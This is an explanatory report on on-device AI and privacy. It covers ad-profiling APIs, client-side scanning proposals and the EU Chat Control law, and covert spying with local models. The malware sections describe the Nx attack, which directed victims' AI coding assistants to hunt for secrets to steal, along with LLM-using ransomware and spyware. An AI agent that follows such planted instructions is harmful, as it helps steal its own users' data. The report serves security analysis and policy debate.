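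FLoC's group numbers changed as people's browsing changed, so a sequence of them could identify a device even though a single number couldn't. In a 2022 study, Alex Berke and Dan Calacci applied FLoC to browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. The sequence was unique for more than half of the devices after three weeks and for more than 95% after four. A tracker could therefore have used it in place of a cookie. The researchers also found no significant risk that the groups revealed people's race or income.

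Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 and replaced it with Topics. Each week, Chrome used a small classifier to sort the sites a person had visited into several hundred public categories, such as "Fitness", and kept the top five. An advertiser could get at most one topic for each of the last three weeks, and 5% of the time Chrome supplied a random one. Google left out sensitive categories such as ethnicity and sexual orientation, and users could see their topics and delete them.

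These limits helped. Nikhil Jha and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker who collected topics over time had up to a 15% to 17% chance of recognising a person among 1,000 visitors to a second site. In a 2024 study, Yohan Beugin and Patrick McDaniel used real browsing histories from about 1,200 people and could re-identify 4% of them after three observations. The studies used different data and attacks, but both suggest that Topics leaked far less than FLoC.

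Ads selected using a profile can also reveal part of it, even if the browser keeps the profile itself secret. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models could infer traits such as party preference and education from the ads that 891 Facebook users had seen.

Topics ended for commercial reasons. In April 2025, after several delays in phasing out third-party cookies, Google decided to keep them, so advertisers could go on tracking people as before. In October it announced that it would retire Topics, citing low adoption. This is some evidence that local profiling won't spread by itself, because companies that can already get the raw data gain little from a coarser, local substitute.

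### What apps are doing now

There is no public evidence that any shipped app profiles its users with a local language model. Few people seem to have looked, and FLoC and Topics were easier to study because Google published how they worked. But here too, developers have little commercial reason to use a local model, because an app with permission to read the calendar can cheaply upload it and analyse it with a much better one.

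Local profiling would appeal most to a company that has promised not to upload its users' data. A photo app could truthfully advertise that "your photos never leave your phone" while sending its server the labels "pregnant" and "in debt".

More detailed records on the phone would make this easier to detect. Apple's App Privacy Report shows when an app has opened the photo library, but not which photos it read. Radway and colleagues want phones to log access to each item. An app that read 10,000 photos would stand out in such a log, even if it sent little data.

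They also suggest that the phone run a local model on new data, so that it can warn the owner about something sensitive, such as a photo of a medical bill, and offer to hide it. This could help people who don't know what their photos reveal. But the operating system would then classify every new photo by how sensitive it is, and the resulting list would be very useful to anyone who wanted to profile the owner.

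## Scanning private messages and photos on the device

Governments and child-protection groups have openly asked for phones that check their owners' photos and messages, mainly for images of child sexual abuse. Many online services already run such checks on their servers, but a server can't read end-to-end encrypted messages. *Client-side scanning* moves the check to the user's device, where software examines messages or photos before encryption or after decryption, looking for content that someone else has specified.

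### How a scan works

Take a messaging app that has to check every photo its users send:

1. A child-protection organisation or an authority decides what the software should find. It supplies fingerprints of known images, or a company trains a model to recognise similar material.
2. The app downloads the list or the model in an update. The owner usually can't read the list, because an offender who could read it would know which images were safe to share.
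3. The user chooses a photo and presses "send".
4. Before encrypting the photo, the app compares its fingerprint with the list, or runs the model to get a score.
5. If the photo matches, or the score is above a threshold, the app can warn the user, refuse to send the photo or report it.
6. Unless it has blocked the photo, the app encrypts it and sends it to the recipient as usual.
7. If the app made a report, a reviewer at the company looks at the photo and may pass it to the police or to a clearing house such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States.

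The scan leaves the encryption intact, so supporters can truthfully say that messages remain encrypted. But a message is no longer private between sender and recipient once a reviewer has a copy. More than 500 scientists made this objection in an open letter of September 2025, arguing that on-device detection, however it is implemented, undermines the protection that encryption provides. The former MEP and privacy campaigner Breyer quotes the letter in *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

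### Known images, new images and conversations

Proposals for scanning cover three tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty.

| Task | Method | Needs language understanding | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding known abuse images | Compare fingerprints with a list | No | Misses anything that isn't on the list |
| Finding new abuse images | A trained classifier judges the picture | No | Has to estimate ages and guess at context |
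| Finding grooming | A model judges a conversation | Yes | Harmless conversations can look similar |

The software finds known images with a *perceptual hash*, a fingerprint that stays almost the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA has worked this way on servers since 2009.

Classifying new images is harder. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. After his phone backed up the photo, Google's software flagged it and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google was still refusing to restore his account when the New York Times reported the case in August 2022. The check ran on Google's servers, but a classifier on the phone would have had the same difficulty, since nothing in the picture showed that it was for a doctor.

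In online *grooming*, an adult approaches a child in order to abuse the child sexually. A list of forbidden words is of little use for detecting it, because a question such as when a girl's parents get home may come from an offender or from an uncle with no bad intent. Companies already use software to detect grooming. Microsoft's Artemis, from 2020, gives a text conversation a risk score based on patterns in earlier cases. Sentinel, which the games company Roblox published in August 2025, uses embeddings to compare users' messages with examples of harmless and harmful chat. Both run on servers and scan chats that aren't end-to-end encrypted.

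In 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ, made the clearest proposal to put a language model on the phone to detect grooming. Their model would run entirely on the device. If a conversation seemed to be becoming dangerous, the app would warn the child and encourage her to report it to a human moderator. The EU's original proposal, from the same year, also covered grooming but left the choice of technology to each provider. No major messaging service is publicly known to use a language model on phones to report grooming.

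### Apple's 2021 plan

Apple came closer than any other large company to introducing client-side scanning that reports what it finds. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known abuse images when uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The checks would not apply to users who turned off iCloud Photos.

The phone would compute a 96-bit fingerprint of each photo with a neural network called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. To make it harder for one government to add its own targets, Apple would include a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied it. The cryptography would hide the result from the phone and its owner. The phone would attach an encrypted "voucher" to each photo, and each matching photo's voucher would contain one share of a key. With fewer than about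 30 shares, Apple's servers could not reconstruct the key or get any information about it. Once an account reached that threshold, Apple's staff could look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the owner to NCMEC.

The threshold was meant to deal with errors. Apple had found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos, but cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million:

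10,000 photos × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 expected false matches

An account with 10,000 innocent photos would thus probably have no false matches, and 30 would be practically impossible. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. This calculation treats errors as independent, but 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene may all produce false matches. It also leaves out false matches that someone causes deliberately.

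Within two weeks, a developer extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of the iPhone's software and published it. Hours later, a researcher produced a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Another developer then found two pairs of unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints in a standard research collection of over a million images. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't the final one, and that its servers would check matches with a second, secret fingerprint before anyone looked at them.

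These *collisions* meant someone could plausibly send a victim innocent-looking pictures that the phone would count as abuse images. An attacker would still have needed fingerprints from the hidden list, 30 successful matches and a way past the second check. Evasion was probably the more serious weakness, because researchers soon showed that tiny changes to a picture could alter its fingerprint, and offenders would have had good reason to make them.

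Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. He wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves. He added that searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" of other kinds, an argument Apple's critics had made two years earlier.

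### A million false alarms a day

Apple's threshold applied to a whole photo library, but a messaging app may have to judge a single message. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, one in a million of them is illegal, and its software catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 illegal messages

1,000 × 90% = 900 correct flags

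999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000 false flags

The software would classify about 99.9% of messages correctly, but only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be roughly one in 1.1 million. Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, also arrives at one million false alarms, but from an error rate of 1% on 100 million harmless items.

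A large company could handle the workload. At 30 seconds per flag, a million flags would take about 8,300 hours, or a little over 1,000 eight-hour shifts. But reviewers would spend nearly all their time looking at strangers' lawful messages. Flagged messages are also likely to be unusually intimate, since family photos of children in the bath and flirting between teenagers are the kinds of content such software mistakes for abuse.

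The share of flags that are correct depends on the task. If software made three errors per 100 million items, as in Apple's test of matching known images, a billion messages would produce 30 false flags, and about 97% of all flags would be correct. False flags are therefore a strong objection to judging new images and conversations, but a much weaker one to matching known images.

Actual reports appear to be correct more often than one time in 1,100. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered about 52% of them relevant under criminal law. But many such reports begin with a known image or a user's complaint, and some companies review content before reporting it, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate software that looks for new material would be. For grooming, the European Commission cited a Microsoft figure that human reviewers confirmed 88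 of every 100 conversations its tool flagged. If one message in a million were illegal, this would require a false-alarm rate of about one in eight million, which seems implausible for software that judges intent. Either grooming was much more common in the chats Microsoft examined, or its reviewers applied a looser standard than a court would.

Scanning only suspects' messages would reduce errors even with the same software. If one in 100 of those messages were illegal, the software would correctly flag 900 of every 100,000 and wrongly flag 99.

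### Can anyone keep the list narrow?

In October 2021, fourteen computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which remains the main technical case against client-side scanning. They were concerned about errors, but their argument would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

A scanner on a phone could reach everything stored on it, while a scan on a server covers only what the user has given to the service. Apple limited its plan to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but that was a policy decision, and a government could demand a different one. The phone's owner also can't tell what the scanner is set to detect. If someone added a picture popular with an opposition movement to the list of targets, its fingerprint would look like any other. A wiretap targets a suspect, but scanning searches every user, so *Bugs in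 Our Pockets* treats it as bulk interception on each device instead of in the network. The scanner would also create security problems, because offenders could practise evading it on their own copies and hackers would have one more program to attack.

Child-protection bodies consider this picture misleading. In its 2023 *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied to academics who had made similar arguments. It said the scanning under discussion would not check media merely stored on a device, and compared it to a smoke alarm rather than a camera in the home. It also noted that technology companies had used related techniques for years. For instance, the Signal app once sent its servers shortened fingerprints of the phone numbers in a user's address book to find out which contacts had the app.

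The smoke alarm comparison works for software that warns the phone's user, but not for software that reports her. The assurance about stored media describes a rule, and Abelson and colleagues doubted that such rules would last. Signal's address-book check is also a poor precedent, because it looked for something the user wanted to find.

Levy and Robinson answered the technical objections more directly. They divided online child sexual abuse into seven kinds of harm, such as grooming and the exchange of images between offenders, and argued that each needs its own safeguards. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these cases. For example, independent child-protection groups could jointly vouch for the list of fingerprints. A language model that only warned a child would avoid most of the surveillance problem, because outsiders could test it and no moderator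 would see the conversation unless the child chose to report it.

Anderson, one of the critics, replied later in 2022 that such models would make too many mistakes with language and that software could not replace the police officers, social workers and teachers who protect children locally. This is a good argument against relying on the model, but it doesn't rule out a modest warning, which can be useful even if it is often wrong. The critics have the better case on the list, because involving several organisations can prevent one rogue entry but not a law that requires all of them to add a new category.

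### The European law

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law against online child sexual abuse, which its opponents call "Chat Control". The original draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The states' November 2025 position no longer required scanning, but critics feared that companies would be pressured to scan "voluntarily" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*).

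A temporary law allowed voluntary scanning from 2021 until it lapsed in April 2026. *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (Breyer, 2026) reports that the Parliament rejected an extension twice in March but let a new version pass on 9 July, even though 314 members voted against it and 276 in favour. At that stage of the procedure, opponents needed a majority of all 720 members to reject it.

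The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, lets providers scan until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, currently scan this way, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. France accepted the law so that reports could resume but objected to the exclusion. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), France called the wording "very broad" and asked the EU not to pre-empt the advice of an expert group on encryption.

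Negotiators have also provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law. They still disagree about every other aspect of scanning. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats.

| | What most member states want | What the Parliament wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose messages | Any user's | Those of specific suspects |
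| Who decides | The provider | A judge |
| Whether the provider must scan | No | Yes, once ordered to |
| What the software may look for | Known images, often new images and grooming too | Known images only |

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November on the member states' positions. At least nine countries wanted providers to be able to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. France and Hungary called the inclusion of grooming a red line. Spain's representative said that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some providers from scanning widely across the EU. France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession by the member states to the Parliament.

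The Commission's point supports a permanent law more than a broad one, because a narrow law could also be clear. The Spanish groups' example does little to justify searching private messages if they found their videos in public posts. The best reason to include new images and grooming is that matching against a list of known images finds a picture only after someone has identified the abuse it shows. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles such lists, urged Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, to secure an agreement "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law before end*).

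The researchers on the other side had published their fifth open letter since 2023. It had 594 signatures on 1 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), and more than 650 a day later. They wrote that there is no reliable way to find new images or grooming in encrypted chats, and that even the fingerprints used to detect known images are less precise and secure than their makers had claimed. Attackers could produce false matches against innocent people. A year earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation had called the same matching technology effective and privacy-preserving. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because a fingerprint that rarely produces accidental errors can still be easy to fool deliberately. The researchers support the Parliament's plan to scan only suspects identified by a judicial authority.

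The exclusion of encrypted messages became less certain on 1 December, when the French news service Contexte published a leaked Irish proposal. The German Bar Association, quoted by Reuter, warns that the proposal would drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow providers to scan on the device. Fazi (2026), in the opinion article *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor*, instead writes that encrypted messages would still be excluded but that the text doesn't rule out scanning them before encryption. He adds that an administrative authority could order a provider to scan all its users without a court's approval. On either reading, a ban on scanning "encrypted communications" may not prevent scanning on the device, because a lawyer could argue that a message isn't encrypted yet when the phone examines it.

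The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their position. Reuter wrote that afternoon and Fazi three days later, but neither reported a decision. The next negotiating round is due on 8 December, and if it fails, the temporary law continues.

### Nudity detection in British phones

Britain has taken a different approach, in which the phone blocks images and doesn't have to report anyone. In December 2025 the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. According to the Financial Times, ministers hoped that Apple and Google would build nudity detection into their operating systems and block such images until users proved they were adults, for example with an official ID or a biometric check. Ministers considered making this compulsory for phones sold in Britain but decided at that point to rely on the companies' cooperation.

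At least one phone already worked much this way. The HMD Fuse, which went on sale in Britain in August 2025, has software called HarmBlock that stops its camera from taking nude pictures and its screen from showing them. HarmBlock works across all apps, and the child can't remove it.

Blocking a picture on the device reveals nothing about it to a company or the police, so it avoids the main harm of a false report. A mistaken block is still annoying, and could matter to a teenager who wants to send a doctor a photo of a rash. The privacy risk for adults comes from having to prove their age to use their own cameras freely, since whoever carries out the check may learn who they are. Because the detector runs in the operating system, it also scans pictures in encrypted apps, and the apps' makers can't prevent this.

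Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the media regulator, Ofcom, to require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse images, including in private messages. During the bill's passage, the government said that Ofcom could do this only where it was technically feasible. The law contains no general exception for end-to-end encryption, so improvements in scanning on the device could allow Ofcom to use this power on encrypted services.

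### Warnings that stay on the phone

In December 2021, Apple released Communication Safety, a modified version of one of its proposals from that year. It looks for nudity in pictures that a child receives or is about to send. If it finds any, it blurs the picture, explains the risks and offers help, and Apple does not learn the result. The original plan would also have notified parents of children under 13 if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway. Apple removed the notification after critics warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents or reveal a gay teenager's sexuality to his family. This changed who received the classifier's result but did not require changing the classifier itself.

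The Canadian Centre cited this feature as an example of client-side scanning that already exists. But a reader of Tsai's blog pointed out that Communication Safety protects children from nude images, whereas the EU proposal is supposed to catch adults who share abuse images. Errors also matter far less with a warning, because if the software blurs a picture of a sand dune, the child can tap the screen and carry on.

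Some phones now do something similar with conversations. On recent Pixel phones, Google's scam detection can use Gemini Nano to monitor a call and sound an alert if, say, a supposed bank employee urges the owner to move her savings. It is off by default, and Google says the feature neither stores the conversation nor sends it to anyone. A similar feature in Google's messaging app shares a suspicious chat only if the user chooses to report it. When Google demonstrated the call feature in May 2024, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that a phone that detects scams could soon detect people seeking an abortion. There is no sign that Google has used the feature this way, but it shows that a phone can analyze a private conversation as it happens, as a grooming detector would have to.

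Turning a warning into a report would take little new code, since the software already produces a result and the phone is already online. The model may already be on the device too. The developer who extracted NeuralHash found it in iPhone software from December 2020, eight months before Apple announced its plan, and Chrome's updates have since put a language model on many computers. There are several obstacles, but none makes such reporting technically impossible.

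One obstacle is the risk of discovery. Researchers can take apart the software, as they did with NeuralHash, and look for the code that sends a report. The code is harder to find if the reports travel inside ordinary encrypted traffic or if a company turns them on for only a few users. The risk does not deter a government that announces the change.

Constitutional law is a stronger barrier in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not those a private company makes on its own initiative. If Congress ordered Apple to scan every phone, courts might treat Apple as an agent of the government and throw out the evidence for lack of a warrant. Federal law therefore requires providers to report abuse images they know about but does not require them to search for such images. In Europe, the confidentiality rules in the ePrivacy Directive protect private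 messages, so voluntary scanning needs a special exception. Lawmakers can widen that exception, but courts can strike it down. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the European Parliament, argues that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

Companies can also refuse. Apple resisted calls to revive its plan, and Signal has objected to proposals for checking every message against "a government-mandated database or AI model". A refusal carries more weight if the company has never built the reporting system, because it can tell a court or a minister that it has no such system to activate. This argument gets weaker as classifiers become standard on phones.

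User control is the easiest safeguard to verify. An adult can turn off scam alerts, and nothing leaves the phone unless she presses "report". Signal can offer similar control within its own app, whose code is public. But it can't control a scanner in the operating system, which could read a message on the screen after Signal had decrypted it.

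## Covert monitoring by spyware, data thieves, partners and employers

Researchers and courts can examine what a scanning law does to phones because the law is public, whereas a thief or jealous partner works in secret. On-device inference would help these spies most if a language model could run on the target's own phone, read everything there and send back only what they want to know. There is no publicly documented case of this. Criminals and at least one government have used malware that uses language models, but in every confirmed attack with enough public detail to show where the model ran, it ran on a company's servers.

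### Human attention as a limit on spying

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) gives the main argument for expecting such cases. Schneier, a security technologist, uses "surveillance" more narrowly than usual, for records of where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, and "spying" for learning what they say. Phones and credit cards made surveillance easy because they produce those records automatically, but spying still took a lot of labor because someone had to listen to the recordings. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, for a population of 16 million, and still relied on a larger number of informants.

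If each target sends and receives 200 messages a day, with 15 words in each, a spy who reads 250 words a minute would need about 12 minutes a day to read one target's messages.

200 × 15 = 3,000 words a day

3,000 ÷ 250 = 12 minutes per target

12 minutes × 1,000 targets = 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts

At 100 tokens a second, a phone could process the same 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens, in 40 seconds, and a thousand phones could do this at the same time.

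Schneier adds that a spy with a searchable archive doesn't need to choose a target in advance. The spy could ask who has discussed a topic in the past month, or who is planning to attend a protest. Du and colleagues argue that language models let people without much expertise carry out attacks on privacy.

A summary makes a phone's contents easier to read, but it doesn't help anyone get into the phone. In 2019, attackers used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, to target about 1,400 devices belonging to WhatsApp users. Easier reading therefore matters most to people who already have access, such as app makers, employers and partners.

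Summaries can also be wrong. Schneier accepts this but replies that human listeners make mistakes too, and that the software is improving quickly. That reply may be adequate for a marketer, who loses little by misjudging a customer, but it is less reassuring for someone whose partner receives a false report of an affair. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) repeats the argument in a law journal and still describes mass spying as about to happen.

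### What a model on the target's device would add

A spy who runs the model on the target's phone needs to send only its conclusions, which for a photo library can be millions of times smaller than the photos. No provider sees the prompts, so none can refuse them, keep a record or close the spy's account. The model also works offline and can save its findings until the phone reconnects.

But spyware worked well before language models. Pegasus could copy messages and turn on a phone's microphone, and its operators could analyse the results on their own computers with any model. A local model would also take up several gigabytes, unless the spyware could use one already on the device. Google's limits on Gemini Nano would make that harder for a hidden app on a phone. On a laptop, spyware could send prompts to a model the owner had set up with Ollama, because Ollama accepts them from other programs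 on the computer.

Battery drain is a smaller obstacle to monitoring text than to monitoring sound or the screen. A model that draws 5 watts and takes a minute to read and summarise a day's messages would use about 0.08 watt-hours, less than half a percent of a typical 19 watt-hour phone battery. Analysing sound or the screen continuously at just 1 watt would use 8 watt-hours in eight hours, about two-fifths of the battery, and might also warm the phone.

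These drawbacks cancel much of the advantage of a local model. Text is small enough to upload without one. Photos, video and sound are harder to upload unnoticed, but they also take far more computing to analyse. A local model would be most useful to a spy who can wait until the phone is charging, or whose target uses a closely monitored network.

### Malware that uses language models

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known ransomware (malware that locks or steals files and demands payment) to use a language model. ESET named it PromptLock. It used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, according to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, rather than on a victim's computer. On 3 September ESET added that they closely resembled a university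 prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had created PromptLock.

ESET said PromptLock used the model "locally", which suggests that it ran on the victim's machine. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the model ran on a separate computer with two powerful graphics cards, connected to the test victims over a local network. The simulated home PC had 8 GB of memory, but the smaller of the two models tested takes up about 14 GB. SecurityWeek also pointed out that typical computers lack the resources to run it.

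The prototype still gives a useful measure of what a data thief could gain from a language model. In each of ten tests on the simulated home PC, the researchers hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred harmless ones. The smaller model picked out 78% of the sensitive files and the larger one 83%. Both then wrote ransom notes tailored to the victim. However, many of the planted files had revealing names, such as "Family_SSN_List". The models would probably do worse on a real disk with many uninformative file names, such as "scan3".

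In the same week, attackers inserted malicious code into Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attack publicly exposed access keys and other secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. The malware collected these with ordinary code, but it also searched the victim's computer for AI programming assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and instructed them to find files worth stealing. Such assistants run on the user's machine but normally send their prompts to models in the cloud.

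This second step, which relied on an AI assistant, succeeded in under a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had such an assistant, and some of those assistants weren't set up properly, refused the request or searched the wrong folder. Wiz counted more than 20,000 stolen files but fewer than 100 valid secrets in them, compared with over 2,000 secrets from the whole first phase of the attack.

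Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists a data thief called QUIETVAULT that also searched victims' computers using the AI tools already installed on them, and published what it found. The description closely matches the Nx malware, so this is probably the same incident. Google also describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator while copying the victim's documents. It used an open-weight language model, but the model ran on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

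PromptSpy, Android malware discovered by ESET, comes closer to spying on a person. It can take screenshots, record the screen as video and capture lock-screen data, according to Help Net Security's *PromptSpy*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) shows that it sends a description of the screen's contents to a Gemini model in the cloud, although Computer Weekly wrote that it uses the phone's "onboard" Gemini service. The model's replies help the malware operate the phone and avoid being closed. An ESET researcher told Computer Weekly that generative AI plays only a minor role, and the screen recording doesn't depend on it.

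| Software | Real victims | Where the model ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptLock, 2025 | None; a research prototype | A separate computer on the researchers' network |
| Nx malware, probably also QUIETVAULT, 2025 | More than 1,700 | Cloud, through assistants on victims' computers |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Yes, in Ukraine | Hugging Face's cloud |
| PromptSpy, 2026 | Unclear | Google's cloud |

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, knew of no malware used in real attacks that relied on a local model to make decisions, and found that attackers still had great difficulty running such models on victims' machines. The two kinds of malware it examined both sent requests to OpenAI's servers, and the answers did not help one of them. Those samples date from late 2025, and small models have improved since. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes a research prototype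 that used the language model built into Copilot+ PCs to try to gain greater control of the computer.

Malware that uses a local model might also escape notice more easily. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that requests to a cloud model probably leave a record that the provider can investigate. But Wiz also gives a simpler explanation for the lack of cases, which is that the criminals in the attacks it reviewed could have achieved the same results more reliably by preparing ordinary code in advance.

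### Files kept by personal agents

A thief can profit from someone else's AI software without using a model. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts, and it keeps notes about its user between tasks. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that this kind of malware had copied one user's OpenClaw files. The malware collected many kinds of potentially sensitive files and wasn't looking for OpenClaw specifically, though Paganini (2026), in *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat*, describes the theft as a shift towards targeting personal agents.

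The stolen files included an access token, a private key for the user's device and the agent's memory. Hudson Rock writes that the memory probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, but doesn't report its actual contents or say whether the victim's model ran locally or in the cloud. The memory files were on the computer either way, so a local model would not have protected them.

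This is one confirmed theft, reported by a company that sells protection against such malware. But the theft required no new technique, and the risk grows as more agents keep readable notes. Encrypting the notes and releasing them only after the owner logs in would help, though malware can wait for the login, as Recall shows.

### Partners and parents

Apps for spying on a partner are often called *stalkerware*. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky detected them on the phones of 31,031 of its users, a count that excludes people with other security software or none. In 2025 a researcher found an exposed database from one such app, Catwatchful, with data from 26,000 victims' phones. The app uploaded photos, messages and locations for its customers to view online.

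Catwatchful did this without a local model, and there is no public evidence that any stalkerware uses one. If a model sent only a daily summary, the stalkerware company would have less raw data to lose in a breach. It could still be worse for the victim, because a partner who never had time to read thousands of messages would learn at once that the victim had contacted a lawyer.

A partner who already has the victim's messages can analyse them with a model on his own laptop, so he doesn't need to put one on her phone. This is probably the easiest way to misuse a local model for spying, and the hardest to detect, since nothing unusual happens on the victim's device. Nobody appears to have measured how common it is.

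Parents can already buy Bark, an American service that analyses children's messages on its servers and alerts parents to signs of problems such as bullying or self-harm. Parents see less than they would with a full copy of the messages, but the company receives the children's data.

Schools use similar services, and their records give some idea of the errors involved. One service, Gaggle, monitors students' school accounts. The Associated Press examined its alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, where officials dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 incidents over ten months as nonissues, including over 200 false alarms triggered by homework. Another district accidentally gave reporters nearly 3,500 unredacted student documents that the monitoring had collected.

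Gaggle, a school monitoring service, combines cloud software with human reviewers. It isn't clear how much it uses language models. Moving the analysis to the child's device could keep a company or school from accumulating a large collection of private writing, but it would not make the alerts more accurate. Where the software runs may also matter little to a child who can't turn it off.

### Employers

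Large employers already use AI to analyse workers' messages. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were customers of Aware, which monitors workplace services such as Slack and Teams. Aware said its data covered about 20 billion interactions by more than 3 million employees. It said its analytics tool reported on groups without naming individuals, though a separate tool could identify people in investigations. The analysis ran in the cloud on messages that employers could already obtain.

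A language model on a work laptop could read whatever the employee opens there, including private webmail and end-to-end encrypted chats. The employer wouldn't need malware, because it controls the laptop. Ordinary monitoring software can already take screenshots, but someone has to look at them. A local model could sort them and report only what interests the employer. There is no documented example of an employer doing this covertly with a language model.

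European law would make such monitoring by employers risky. In December 2024 France's data-protection regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring that included regular screenshots of employees' computers. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, which language models analyse best, but data-protection law still applies to that text.

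### Glasses and home cameras

Cameras collect data about people who may not know a device is present. In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this with Meta's camera glasses. Their system identified strangers from the video and used a language model to help assemble details such as home addresses and phone numbers. The glasses only supplied the video, and online services identified the people and searched for their details. The students did not release their code.

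Google's Home Brief, introduced in 2025, uses Gemini to turn hours of home camera footage into a short account of the day. Amazon's Ring cameras can learn to recognise up to 50 familiar faces. Both companies do this analysis in the cloud. Few people would watch a whole day's footage themselves, so these features remove the same limit that Schneier describes.

Frigate, a free program for security cameras, can do similar work at home. It can send pictures to a model running in Ollama, which describes the people and vehicles in them. This keeps the owner's recordings away from Google and Amazon, but it does much less for the privacy of a neighbour who walks past every morning, because the owner can search for her by description and no company can limit the searches. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a home camera that films a public space falls outside the household exemption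 from data-protection law, so the neighbour would have legal rights against the owner if she discovered what he was doing.

### Providers that can refuse

Cloud providers can make these kinds of misuse harder. In the Nx attack, Claude refused almost a quarter of the malware's requests. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PromptSpy. Raz and colleagues limited their tests to open-weight models partly because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and can suspend the accounts involved.

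Open-weight models can also refuse. In the home PC tests, the larger model often refused to extract the contents of the sensitive files it had identified. That step succeeded in 20% of its runs, compared with 90% for the smaller model. But no company can ban someone from using a model that is already on their computer, and an attacker can retrain the model or switch to one that refuses less.

Provider oversight has large gaps, too. Google's 2026 report describes attackers who buy anonymous access to cloud models or move from one trial account to the next, and PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access tokens. Oversight also reduces everyone else's privacy, because a provider detects abuse by examining prompts. Apple gives up much of this ability in Private Cloud Compute to keep prompts private, so cloud models can lack oversight as well as local ones.

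### Local models as a defence

A local model can remove personal details from a prompt before it is sent to a stronger cloud model. OpenAI has released a small open-weight model for this purpose, called Privacy Filter, which looks for eight kinds of information, including names, addresses and passwords. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that it performs less well outside English and can't guarantee anonymity. OpenAI recommends that a person check the result in sensitive cases.

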